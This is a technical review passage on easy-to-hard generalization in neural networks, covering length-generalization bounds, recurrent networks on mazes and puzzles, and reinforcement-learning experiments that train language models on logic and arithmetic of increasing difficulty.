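Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, credit earlier work with proving part of the conjecture. That proof guarantees generalization once the training inputs are long enough, but does not establish how long. Izzo and colleagues consider two idealized one-layer transformers, which could be the true rule and the learned model. If their outputs differ by at most ε on all inputs up to length N, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on inputs of any length, for some N of order

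max(2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε²)

In the first term, p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. In the second, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of positions after which the encoding repeats, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, and τ is the number of steps back within which attention can depend on distance. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second term by 64. For any long input, the proof constructs a short one with nearly the same proportions of the tokens that matter. Both transformers process the two inputs almost identically, so if they agree on the short one, they also agree on the long one.

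The formula gives a sufficient training length, but shorter inputs may also work. Its assumptions also rule out the problem of new positions, because the encoding repeats and distance matters only up to τ. In ordinary addition, though, the distance to the matching digit exceeds any fixed τ once the numbers are long enough. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) discusses how its framework could include position encodings and describes rotary encoding as especially hard to capture in theory.

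### Knowing when to stop

A model that computes every digit correctly can still end the answer in the wrong place. If no training answer had more than 41 digits, the model was never trained to continue past the 41st digit.

*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, separated this problem from the rest of the task. In one example, the model must find the most common symbol in a sequence and write it once for every symbol in the input, so ABBABB becomes BBBBBB. Cheng compared this with a version that requires only one B.

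| Version | Accuracy at lengths 41–50 | Accuracy at lengths 91–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the symbol once | 98% | 92% |
| Repeat it to the input's length | 0% | 0% |
| Repeat it, with the true length supplied | 93% | 90% |

The model had learned to find the most common symbol, and it scored zero almost entirely because it stopped at the wrong point. But giving the model the true length makes the task easier, because it otherwise has to work out the length itself.

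Cheng also tested the RASP-L conjecture on 137 tasks generated from short programs. The models mastered the training lengths but scored close to zero on longer inputs. In about 13% of cases they produced the right content but did not stop correctly. Supplying the true length helped mainly on tasks where the output repeated one symbol many times, and accuracy on most other tasks stayed near zero.

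Cheng concludes that the conjecture fails, but the generated programs differ from those the conjecture describes. The generated programs turn the whole input into the whole output at once, while a language model writes one token at a time and has to find the matching input token at each step. A program that is short when it produces the whole output at once may be much longer when it has to produce one token at a time. The code for the generated tasks also lets a position use information from later positions, which RASP-L normally forbids.

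The remaining failures probably don't come from untrained position values, because Cheng shifted the positions of each training input by a random amount, which exposed the model to later positions. But shifting an entire input doesn't change the distances within it, so in a longer test input the model still has to look back further than it did in training.

Other experiments avoid the stopping problem by design. Ruoss and colleagues gave the network one empty slot for each token of the answer. Nevermann and Gros tested their models with teacher forcing, which also prevents one mistake from causing others. The scores from these experiments measure whether the model can produce the right content, not whether it can complete an answer on its own.

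### Controls before blaming difficulty

If a model trained on sums of up to 40 digits fails on 100-digit sums with long carry chains, researchers should first test it on 100-digit sums with no carries. These have the same positions and distances, so if the model fails on them too, its failure on the original sums is weak evidence that it has trouble with carries. Researchers should also score the answers with the true length supplied, to find out how many errors come from stopping at the wrong point.

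As with the long but shallow Boolean expressions in the previous section, it is better to train on 100-digit sums with short carry chains and test on sums of the same length with long ones, so that the test has no new positions or distances. When harder instances have to be longer, randomized positions can make the test positions somewhat less unfamiliar. Index hints can help more, provided that finding the right token is not the skill being tested.

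The model also has to master the easy instances first. Altabaa and colleagues counted a run as a success only if it reached the required accuracy at all five training sizes as well as the larger ones. Without this condition, researchers could mistake a failure to learn the task for a failure to transfer.

Several encodings and many runs are also necessary. If one run in five generalizes, none of the runs in a five-run study will generalize about a third of the time. A study should report the best run, which shows what the network can learn, and the spread across runs, which shows how reliably training achieves this.

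Finally, the study needs H, the same network's accuracy after training on the long, hard sums. If H is low too, the problem is not specific to transfer from easy instances.

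## How much computation the network can spend on one instance

A network that can find the right digits at every position may still have too few steps to solve the instance. A network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of sequential operations on every instance, but a harder instance may need more. In the prefix-sum task, for example, the network replaces each bit in a string with 1 if the number of ones up to and including that bit is odd, and with 0 if it is even, so 1011 becomes 1101. The last output bit depends on every input bit, and combining them takes more steps when the string is longer.

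How far information travels in one layer depends on the type of layer. A convolutional layer updates each position using only nearby ones, often just the neighbor on each side. In a 44-bit string, the first bit is 43 positions from the last, so its information needs at least 43 such layers to get there. A transformer's attention can reach any token in a single layer.

Ma and Sojoudi work out how much faster for graph search. They construct a transformer that, before each move, checks whether any unvisited neighbor leads to the goal within a limited number of steps. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look ahead

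1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps. The first two layers record which vertices are one step away, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the last layer chooses the move. Six layers therefore look 9 steps ahead and ten layers look 129 steps ahead. If the goal is further away, the network tries branches one at a time and backs up at dead ends.

The formula describes one set of weights that works, so it is not an upper limit. The six-layer network that Saparov and colleagues trained handled lookaheads of up to 20, although they measure lookahead somewhat differently. The formula also doesn't guarantee that training will find such weights. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training succeeds, but only for a two-layer version without the extra lookahead, with the first layer set by hand and the training data carefully balanced. Their network also has to become wider as the graph grows.

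A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in one pass, whatever the type of layer. A language model can take more steps by writing a reasoning trace, and a network can take more internally by applying the same layers repeatedly.

### Repeating one block

A recurrent, or looped, network applies one block of layers many times:

u_j = T(u_(j−1), x)

Here x is the instance, u_j is the network's internal state after round j, and T is the block, which has the same weights in every round. After K rounds, a small output network P turns the final state into the answer, P(u_K). Because the rounds share weights, a researcher can train the network with K = 30 and test it with K = 300. An ordinary feed-forward network has different weights in each layer, so any layers added at test time would have no trained weights.

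For prefix sums, T could make each position combine its own bit with its left neighbor's current result. On 1011, the first result is correct after one round, the second after two, and the whole answer after four. An eight-bit string takes eight rounds of the same rule. If the network learns this rule on short strings, it needs only more rounds to solve longer ones.

### Prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles

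*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on three tasks. Its networks were convolutional, so they applied the same local rule everywhere and largely avoided the problem of untrained positions.

| Task | Easy training instances | Hard test instances | Does the input grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 40 and 44 bits | Yes |
| Mazes | 9×9 | 13×13 | Yes |
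| Chess puzzles | Rated below 1,385 | Rated above 1,385 | No |

Recurrent networks with 48 layers, or 11 rounds, solved 35% of 40-bit strings, while feed-forward networks with 48 layers solved 23%. Running the recurrent networks for more rounds than in training made a larger difference, raising their accuracy on longer strings to over 90%. In the maze task, networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes, and running them for five more rounds raised this to over 70%.

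Greater depth alone did not give feed-forward networks the same ability. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some with up to 528 layers, and the best solved 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit strings. Yet when they trained both kinds of network on the harder instances, both solved more than 99% of new prefix sums and more than 97% of new mazes, so H in the supervision gap recovered was close to 100% for both. The feed-forward networks therefore had enough layers for problems of this size, but they lacked the weight sharing between rounds that encourages recurrent networks to learn a repeatable step.

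Of the three tasks, only chess changes difficulty without changing the size of the input. Each puzzle is a position from a real game, always on an 8×8 board, with one best move. The difficulty ratings come from Lichess, a chess website, where a puzzle's rating rises when players fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. Extra rounds helped here too, but only modestly. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs. For instance, a puzzle could be hard for people because the best move looks unnatural. A fixed board also doesn't guarantee that hard and easy positions look alike.

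Chess results in a later study, *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022), help separate transfer from general ability. The best recurrent network solved 94.2% of new easy puzzles and 82.7% of harder ones, while a feed-forward network solved 83.2% and 61.2%. The recurrent network led by 11 percentage points on easy puzzles and 21.5 on harder ones, so about half of its lead on the harder puzzles was already present on the easy ones. On much harder puzzles, all the networks seemed to reach a ceiling.

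### When more rounds make the answer worse

The original recurrent networks received the instance only at the start, so their rule was u_j = T(u_(j−1)), without x. Small errors in the state could build up until it no longer represented the problem. Bansal and colleagues call the resulting drop in accuracy overthinking, and they made two changes to prevent it. Recall supplies the instance again in every round. Progressive training runs the network for a random number of rounds and then trains it to improve the resulting state. Because the network has no information about how many rounds have passed, it has to learn a step that works at any stage.

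They trained networks on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes with at most 30 rounds, then tested them on far larger instances:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 0% |
| Recurrent with progressive training | 11.3% | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 96.2% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent with both | 97.1% | 97.3% |

The mazes took nearly 1,000 rounds. With 2,000 rounds, a network with both changes solved 74 out of 100 mazes of size 201×201 and got a single pixel wrong in 20 others. These results come only from successful training runs, because Bansal and colleagues left out networks that scored below 99% on the training data. That removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks.

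Another experiment indicates that networks with recall keep comparing their state with the instance. Bansal and colleagues ran a network on one maze for 50 rounds, then continued from that state with a different maze as input. Networks with recall solved the new maze in nearly all cases, while those without it never did.

Recall alone was not always enough. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on easy chess puzzles. Without progressive training, accuracy on harder puzzles peaked at 80.8% after about 30 rounds and fell to 0.9% by round 50. With progressive training, it was still 83.5% at round 50. Reporting only the best round would have made the two networks look similar, and choosing that round requires the answers to the test puzzles. Studies of recurrent networks should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance or use a stopping rule that doesn't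 depend on the answers.

Success at one size can also give false confidence about larger instances. Bansal and colleagues trained maze networks with an objective that puts more weight on later rounds, and these networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

### Which method the maze network learned

The success on large mazes suggests that the network learned an algorithm for solving them. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* by changing properties of the maze other than its size. They used the recurrent network from Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and another group's network, PI-Net, which searches for a stable state instead of running for a set number of rounds. Both networks were trained on 9×9 mazes that had no loops and always started at a dead end.

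Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net on mazes of different sizes, size being the usual difficulty parameter. With 3,000 rounds, it solved all 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. These sizes count the walls, so the smallest mazes have 25 rooms and the largest have 2,500.

When mazes could start at a place with more than one exit, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes, the size used in training, fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell from 100% to 94%. Accuracy fell further with each additional exit, even though the change seems trivial to a person and doesn't make the maze larger. Running the networks for longer did not fix the problem, and the share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew.

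Adding loops by removing walls had a much larger effect. Both networks' accuracy collapsed as the share of removed walls rose, even though Knutson and colleagues counted any shortest path as correct. DT-Net's output no longer changed after 30 rounds.

The way DT-Net failed on loops points to a particular method, dead-end filling. This algorithm repeatedly blocks every open square that has only one open neighbor, except for the start and the goal. Suppose a corridor runs

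> start – A – B – goal

and a side passage leads from B to C and on to D. The first round blocks D, which has only one open neighbor. C is now a dead end, so the second round blocks it, and only the correct path remains. But if D also opens onto A, the squares A, B, C and D form a loop. None of them is a dead end, so the algorithm blocks nothing and returns the whole loop along with the path.

DT-Net made the same mistake. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, including mazes where both were wrong. PI-Net's output often looked similar but had pieces missing.

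DT-Net's behavior does not fully match dead-end filling, because it often failed on mazes where the start has several exits. Dead-end filling can solve these mazes. If the start in the example also opened onto a square E that led nowhere, the first round would block E. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude that DT-Net learned dead-end filling only approximately.

These results show that transfer along one difficulty parameter does not establish that a network has learned the intended algorithm. A maze without loops has only one path, so dead-end filling and a true shortest-path search give the same answer at every size. A researcher who tested only size would find that 100% of the supervision gap was recovered, because DT-Net solved every large maze and training on hard mazes could not improve on that. A test can separate two methods only if it includes instances on which they disagree,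 such as mazes with loops.

Knutson and colleagues describe the failure as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not elsewhere. They also trained new networks on more varied data, using 9×9 mazes in which each wall had a small chance of being missing. A 1% chance greatly improved overall accuracy on a test set that included loops. However, these networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and their errors no longer matched any algorithm that Knutson and colleagues could identify. Dead-end filling needs only local information, whereas finding the shortest path around a loop requires comparing distances, which may be harder to learn in a form that works at every size.

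They also tested Bansal and colleagues' explanation for the network's success, which was that its state settles at a fixed point once it has found the answer. After 3,000 rounds, DT-Net was usually alternating between two states, as on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59×59, but its answers were still correct. PI-Net always settled on a single state but failed on some large mazes. A stable state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

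### Recursive models on Sudoku and larger mazes

More recent recurrent models have drawn attention for solving hard puzzles with few weights. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which has 27 million weights and two repeated blocks. One block updates its state at every step and the other only after several steps. HRM makes up to 16 passes over a puzzle, each starting from the state the previous one reached, and training compares its answer with the correct one after every pass. The full 16 passes are equivalent to 384 layers.

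In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two blocks with a single two-layer block. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has at most 7 million weights. It solved 87.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. On Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes, it solved 85%, compared with 75% for HRM.

Her comparisons on Sudoku suggest that repetition itself matters. Reducing the effective depth of each pass from 42 layers to 12 lowered TRM's accuracy to 73.7%. Using a larger block of four layers with fewer repetitions also lowered accuracy, to 79.5%, even though the effective depth rose slightly to 48 layers and the amount of computation was about the same.

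HRM's two-speed design may explain less of its success than its name suggests. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a competition based on the ARC grid puzzles. In that analysis, checking the answer after every pass raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, but the two-speed design added only about three points over an ordinary network. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that when HRM solved a maze, it nearly always had the answer within the first few passes. In other cases, its state drifted toward a wrong answer, which threw off the rest of the run.

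HRM's Sudoku training used altered copies of each puzzle in addition to the 1,000 examples that Wang and colleagues emphasize. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 1,000 copies per puzzle, which makes 1,001,000 training puzzles in total. HRM's "near-perfect" Sudoku accuracy refers to the full version of the dataset, which has about 3.83 million training puzzles according to *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026).

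None of these scores measures easy-to-hard transfer, because the models were trained and tested on the same kind of hard puzzles. Correct solutions to Maze-Hard can also be marked wrong, because a maze can have several shortest paths and the answer key contains only one. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses Maze-Unique, in which every maze has exactly one path. This fixes the grading but removes the loops, so dead-end filling would solve every maze. Keeping the loops and accepting any shortest path, as Knutson and colleagues did, is a better test of what a model has learned.

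Tran and colleagues turned both kinds of puzzle into tests of easy-to-hard transfer. Their training method, DART, slightly blurs the correct answers and adds a second network, called a critic, that learns to distinguish the model's answers from the blurred ones. DART rewards the model for answers the critic cannot distinguish from the blurred ones.

After training on 9×9 mazes, networks with recall averaged 73.9% on 31×31 mazes with the standard method and 99.9% with DART. Results with the standard method varied widely between runs, with one solving nearly every maze and another leveling off at about 48%. The comparison may also overstate DART's advantage. With progressive training, Tran and colleagues' networks reached 75.0% on 31×31 mazes, whereas Bansal and colleagues reported 97.3% on much larger ones. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes the target answers slightly less certain,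 reached 98.2% without a critic.

Tran and colleagues trained TRM on Sudoku boards with 20% of the cells hidden (about 16 of 81) and tested it on boards with more hidden cells. The table gives its accuracy at two effective depths per pass.

| Cells hidden | Standard, 42 layers | Standard, 84 layers | DART, 84 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
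| 50% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 38.5% |

Doubling the depth made almost no difference, unlike in the maze and prefix-sum experiments. Tran and colleagues' explanation is that Sudoku can require a solver to try a number, check it and go back, and these models have no explicit mechanism for doing so. But TRM does well on Sudoku-Extreme, whose puzzles take an average of 22 backtracking steps according to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025). TRM can apparently learn to solve such puzzles when it trains on them.

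The answer key could also be part of the explanation. Suppose a solved board has 3 and 7 in two cells of one row, with 7 and 3 directly below them, and the four cells occupy only two 3×3 boxes. Swapping the 3s and 7s gives another valid board. If all four cells are hidden, the puzzle has at least two solutions, and the network cannot tell from the puzzle which one is in the answer key. By a rough estimate, a solved board has a dozen such rectangles. If the generator hides cells at random, at least one rectangle would be completely hidden on about 9% of boards at 30% masking, 27% at 40% and 54% at 50%. A grader that accepts only the original board would then mark some correct solutions wrong, and extra rounds could not prevent this.

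## Training language models on easy instances

A language model can write a longer reasoning trace for a harder instance, but it has to learn to use the extra steps well. Developers often teach this through reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. The choice of training instances largely determines how far the skill extends beyond the training difficulty.

The experiments below mostly use an algorithm called GRPO or a variant of it. The model writes a group of answers to each problem. If an answer earns a reward R, training makes it more or less likely in proportion to

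A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage A is +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the instance. An instance is therefore useful only if the model already solves it sometimes but not always.

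### Proofs built backward from the answer

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* measured how much training a model needs on deeper problems. Its generator, ScaleLogic, starts from a conclusion such as "Alice is garop" and adds a rule that leads to it, then a rule that leads to the first rule's condition, and so on until the proof is D rules deep. Any conditions that no rule leads to become given facts. Each step introduces a new nonsense word, so every conclusion has exactly one proof.

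The generator builds four proofs this way and corrupts one randomly chosen fact or rule in three of them, usually by deleting it. The model has to name the one conclusion that still follows. Here is a problem with D = 2, cut down to two of the four candidates:

> Alice is bexor. If Alice is sudil, Alice is wopen. If Alice is tulim, Alice is garop. Alice is fenak. If Alice is bexor, Alice is tulim.
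>
> (A) Alice is wopen. (B) Alice is garop.

The answer is B. The rule "If Alice is fenak, Alice is sudil" is missing, so A no longer follows. A check with Z3, a program that settles logical questions exactly, found no wrong labels in 1,000 problems from each configuration.

Choosing at random what to corrupt prevents a model from always looking for the gap in the same place. It also makes the problems slightly shallower than D indicates, because a solver can work backward from all four candidates and stop once three have failed. In the simplest logic, the last of the three gaps is on average about three quarters of the way down. But this distance grows in proportion to D, so D remains a reasonable measure of relative difficulty.

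A separate setting controls how rich the logic is. The simplest version has only if-then rules with one condition, so solving it is equivalent to finding a path in a graph. Richer versions add "and", then "not", then "or", and finally rules that apply to anyone instead of a named person.

### What greater depth costs

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, in a version that doesn't write a long reasoning trace by default. For each D, they trained a separate copy on depths 1 to D in equal numbers and counted the training steps T until it solved 90% of new problems from the same configuration. In every logic, the results closely followed a power law:

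T = a × D^γ

The number of steps T is proportional to D^γ, where D is the depth, so doubling the depth multiplies T by 2^γ. For the richest logic, γ is 2.60, so doubling the depth takes about six times as many steps.

| Logic | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
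| Adding rules about anyone | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

Counting only training steps underestimates how fast the required computation grows, because each step takes more computation when prompts and responses are longer. For the richest logic, total computation grows as depth to the power of 3.12, so doubling the depth takes nearly nine times as much.

Prompt length is unlikely to explain the differences between the logics, even though richer rules take more words to state. A model trained to depth 96 with if-then rules only had prompts of about 3,000 tokens and needed 80 steps, while a model trained to depth 8 with the richest logic had prompts of 744 tokens and needed 98 steps. The researchers also added empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the if-then rules to make them look like the richer ones. At depth 24, this raised the number of steps from 20 to 25, whereas rules with a real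 "and" took 95.

Within each logic, however, prompts still get longer as proofs get deeper. With if-then rules, the average prompt had 725 tokens when D was 16 and 2,060 when it was 64. The exponents therefore measure the combined effect of deeper proofs and longer prompts.

A power law fitted the data better than an exponential curve, which would make large depths impractical much sooner. But for the richest logic, the fit covers only depths up to 14, with a single run at most depths. The exponents had the same ordering in an 8-billion-parameter model, and a smaller set of tests on another developer's model gave a similar result.

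### How far beyond the training depth a model gets

The results so far concern how much training hard instances require. To measure easy-to-hard transfer, the researchers took models trained on the richest logic and tested them at depths not included in their training. They raised the response limit from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens so that models would not fail just because their responses were cut off.

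Training at greater depth extended the range of problems a model could solve. For the two models trained up to depths 12 and 14, accuracy fell along nearly the same curve when plotted against the ratio of test depth to training depth. At about three times the training depth, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model loses most of its skill before that point. At depth 28, twice the deepest training setting, it still scored 40%. But if it guesses whenever it can't find the proof, it solves only about 20% of the problems and guesses a quarter of the other 80% correctly.

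This is still further than the small graph-search transformers got without a reasoning trace, which was from a lookahead of 12 to one of 14. The tasks and models differ too much for the comparison to show how much of the difference is due to the trace.

The supervision gap recovered at depth 28 is unknown because nobody trained a model at that depth to obtain H. Training to depth 14 took 414 steps, and training to depth 28 would take about 2,500 if the power law continued to hold.

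*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* concludes that language models' architecture does not fundamentally prevent them from learning long chains of reasoning. The training results support this for the depths tested, since the same network learned every one of them. In the transfer tests, however, models dropped to guessing at a fixed multiple of their training depth, so they either had not learned a method for proofs of any depth or did not carry it out reliably.

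### Why training on hard instances alone is slower

For the logic with "and", the researchers compared three ways of choosing the training instances. One was a curriculum, which starts with easy instances and moves to harder ones as the model improves. Theirs began with depths up to 8 and added four more whenever recent training accuracy reached 70%.

| Training instances | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
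|---|---|---|
| Curriculum up to depth D | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Depths 1 to D in equal numbers | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Depth D only | 2.36 | 5.1 times |

The gap widens as problems get deeper. Going from depth 8 to depth 24 multiplies the number of steps by about 4 with a curriculum, 6 with an even mix and 13 with hard instances alone. Hard-only training also gave the most variable results. A curriculum also helped with the richest logic, lowering the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

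The 90% target may exaggerate the disadvantage of hard-only training. If each model is tested on the same mix of depths it was trained on, a model trained on all depths can reach 90% partly by solving shallow problems, while a hard-only model has to solve 90% of problems at depth D. This doesn't affect the comparison between the curriculum and the even mix, because the curriculum ends with the even mix.

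The researchers argue that a curriculum teaches the model to write long reasoning traces earlier. With the other two methods, responses stayed short for longer as D increased, and accuracy began to rise only after the responses got longer. The multiple-choice format may also matter. Guessing gives at least one correct answer in about 90% of groups of eight responses, so hard instances produce a training signal, but at first it mostly rewards lucky guesses.

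*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) 2025) proves a theorem about an extreme case of the same problem. The task is k-fold composition, which uses permutations. A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items, such as 1→3, 2→1, 3→2. The model has to learn k hidden permutations, which are the same in every instance, and each instance supplies k more. To find the answer, the model starts with an item and alternates between applying supplied and hidden permutations until it has used them all.

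If every training instance uses all k hidden permutations, knowing one of them hardly helps to predict the answer, because the others still scramble the result. This small advantage shrinks exponentially as k grows. A learner would have to get nearly all the permutations right before its predictions noticeably improved. Three items have six possible permutations, so ten hidden permutations can be combined in 6^10, or about 60 million, ways.

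Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that a broad class of learners, called statistical-query learners, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k to learn the hard instances. These learners use only approximate averages over the data, and the number of averages they can request grows only polynomially with k. Theorists often use this class to model training by gradient descent. The bound does not cover every algorithm, and the examples themselves contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations.

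Adding easier instances removes the obstacle. An instance with a single hidden permutation directly shows what that permutation does to one item. Once the network has learned the short compositions, it can join them into longer ones, much as the graph-search networks merged sets of reachable vertices. The paper proves that gradient descent can then train a transformer whose number of layers grows only with log k, using a number of examples polynomial in k. This works whether the instances arrive in order of difficulty or all lengths are mixed from the start.

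The theorem shows that easy instances can make hard ones learnable, but it does not establish easy-to-hard transfer, in which easy data alone would be enough. In both successful methods, the training instances go up to k, the difficulty on which the model is tested. Even if the network could learn every hidden permutation from short instances, it would still have to learn to chain k of them, and the proof gives no guarantee for lengths missing from training.

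In ScaleLogic, training only on hard instances was slow, but not exponentially slow over the depths tested. One likely reason is that a pretrained language model can already apply a single if-then rule, whereas the learner in the theorem starts with no information about the hidden permutations.

### Instances just beyond what the model can do

When a developer does not disclose its pretraining data, it is difficult to establish what its model already knows. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models entirely on generated word problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. It measures a problem's size more than its reasoning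 depth, since some operations can happen in parallel.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the models on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations) and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

The study measured both pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. An increase in pass@1 alone suggests that training made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. An increase in pass@128 is better evidence of new ability.

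On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the training range. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by as much as 42 points. The gains transferred from easy to hard, extending to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. They disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

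The 11–14 range worked because the pretrained model occasionally solved those problems. If a model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, it has a 47% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about 3% of groups of six answers contain a correct one. Such groups are rare, but over 200,000 samples they give the model something to learn from. If it succeeds on only 0.01% of attempts, the share of groups with a correct answer falls to 0.06%.

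Training directly on the hardest problems was less effective than training on easier ones, as with the deepest star graphs. Here too, the score from training on hard problems (H in the supervision gap recovered) would not be an upper limit on the score from training on easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and updating the selection as the model improves. This is sensible when a program can grade every answer, but when people supply the labels, it works only for problems they can label reliably.

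Pretraining also needed to include a little of the subject matter. In another experiment, models were pretrained on problems of all sizes in one setting, such as zoos, but only on two-operation problems in another, such as schools. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models did not learn to solve harder problems in the second setting if it made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but a 1% share was enough for them to solve problems with 20 operations.

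Another experiment split a fixed amount of computation between next-token training and reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of it for next-token training gave the best pass@1 within that range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a shorter period of next-token training worked better, with most of the computation then used for reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues propose that their results explain why some researchers find that reinforcement learning adds new abilities and others find that it only sharpens old ones. Differences in pretraining coverage could well be part of the reason, but this experiment can't confirm that for models trained on ordinary text, because it used tiny models trained only on generated arithmetic.

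### Expressions of equal length but different shapes

Problems of the same size can differ in difficulty because of how the parts of their solutions fit together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

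Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested on puzzles with five or six. The table gives the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

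The models transferred some skill to larger puzzles, and their accuracy on five-number puzzles rose above the untrained model's. But the standard is generous, since a puzzle counts as solved if one of 32 attempts succeeds. If all five-number puzzles were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 3.5% of attempts would still score 68%. The models soon produced most types of five-number expression at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably.

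To compare puzzles of the same size, Park and colleagues sorted solutions by shape, meaning the last operation and how many numbers are on each side of it. The table below covers four-number expressions whose last operation is division. Accuracy is the share of answers of each shape that were correct, and the examples all equal 24.

| Numbers on each side | Example | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
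| Two and two | (50 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) | 88% | 91% |
| Three and one | (5 × 9 + 3) ÷ 2 | 77% | 83% |
| One and three | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) | 61% | 80% |

All three examples have four numbers and three operations. The balanced shape is easiest partly because its two brackets can be worked out separately, which makes it only two operations deep, the same as a three-number puzzle. The other two shapes are three operations deep, but the smallest model did much worse on the one where the complicated part comes last.

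Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. In the last example, the model has to write "8 ÷" before the bracket that makes it a good start. The first move in a star graph poses a similar problem.

Their results suggest that the bottleneck is less fundamental than they claim. It shrinks as models get larger. For expressions that end with a subtraction, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the complicated part on the right (86%) than on the left (84%). The bottleneck also did not appear when they trained a model on supplied solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. That model writes its answer in the same order, so left-to-right writing alone can't be the cause. Reinforcement learning depends on the model finding a solution itself, and expressions that require planning may be harder to find by chance.

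Shape is a property of the solution rather than the puzzle, so it is not a difficulty parameter in the usual sense. A puzzle may have several solutions, and a model can produce one with an easier shape.

The usual method of generating Countdown puzzles would have hidden these differences. It draws a random expression and keeps it if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. A sum such as A + B + C + D can arise in 120 ways, because four numbers can be ordered in 24 ways and bracketed in five, while A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) can arise in only one. The limit on the result also makes each multiplication or division about a tenth as likely as an addition or subtraction. Park and colleagues therefore chose the type of expression first, then looked for numbers that fit it.

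This control also let them test new expression shapes without increasing the expressions' size. They removed from training every expression of the form A ÷ B + C and every four-number expression that extends it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these expressions, beginning with the three-number version. Before this training, the model could already produce them but rarely applied them to the right puzzles, so training seems to have taught it when to use them.

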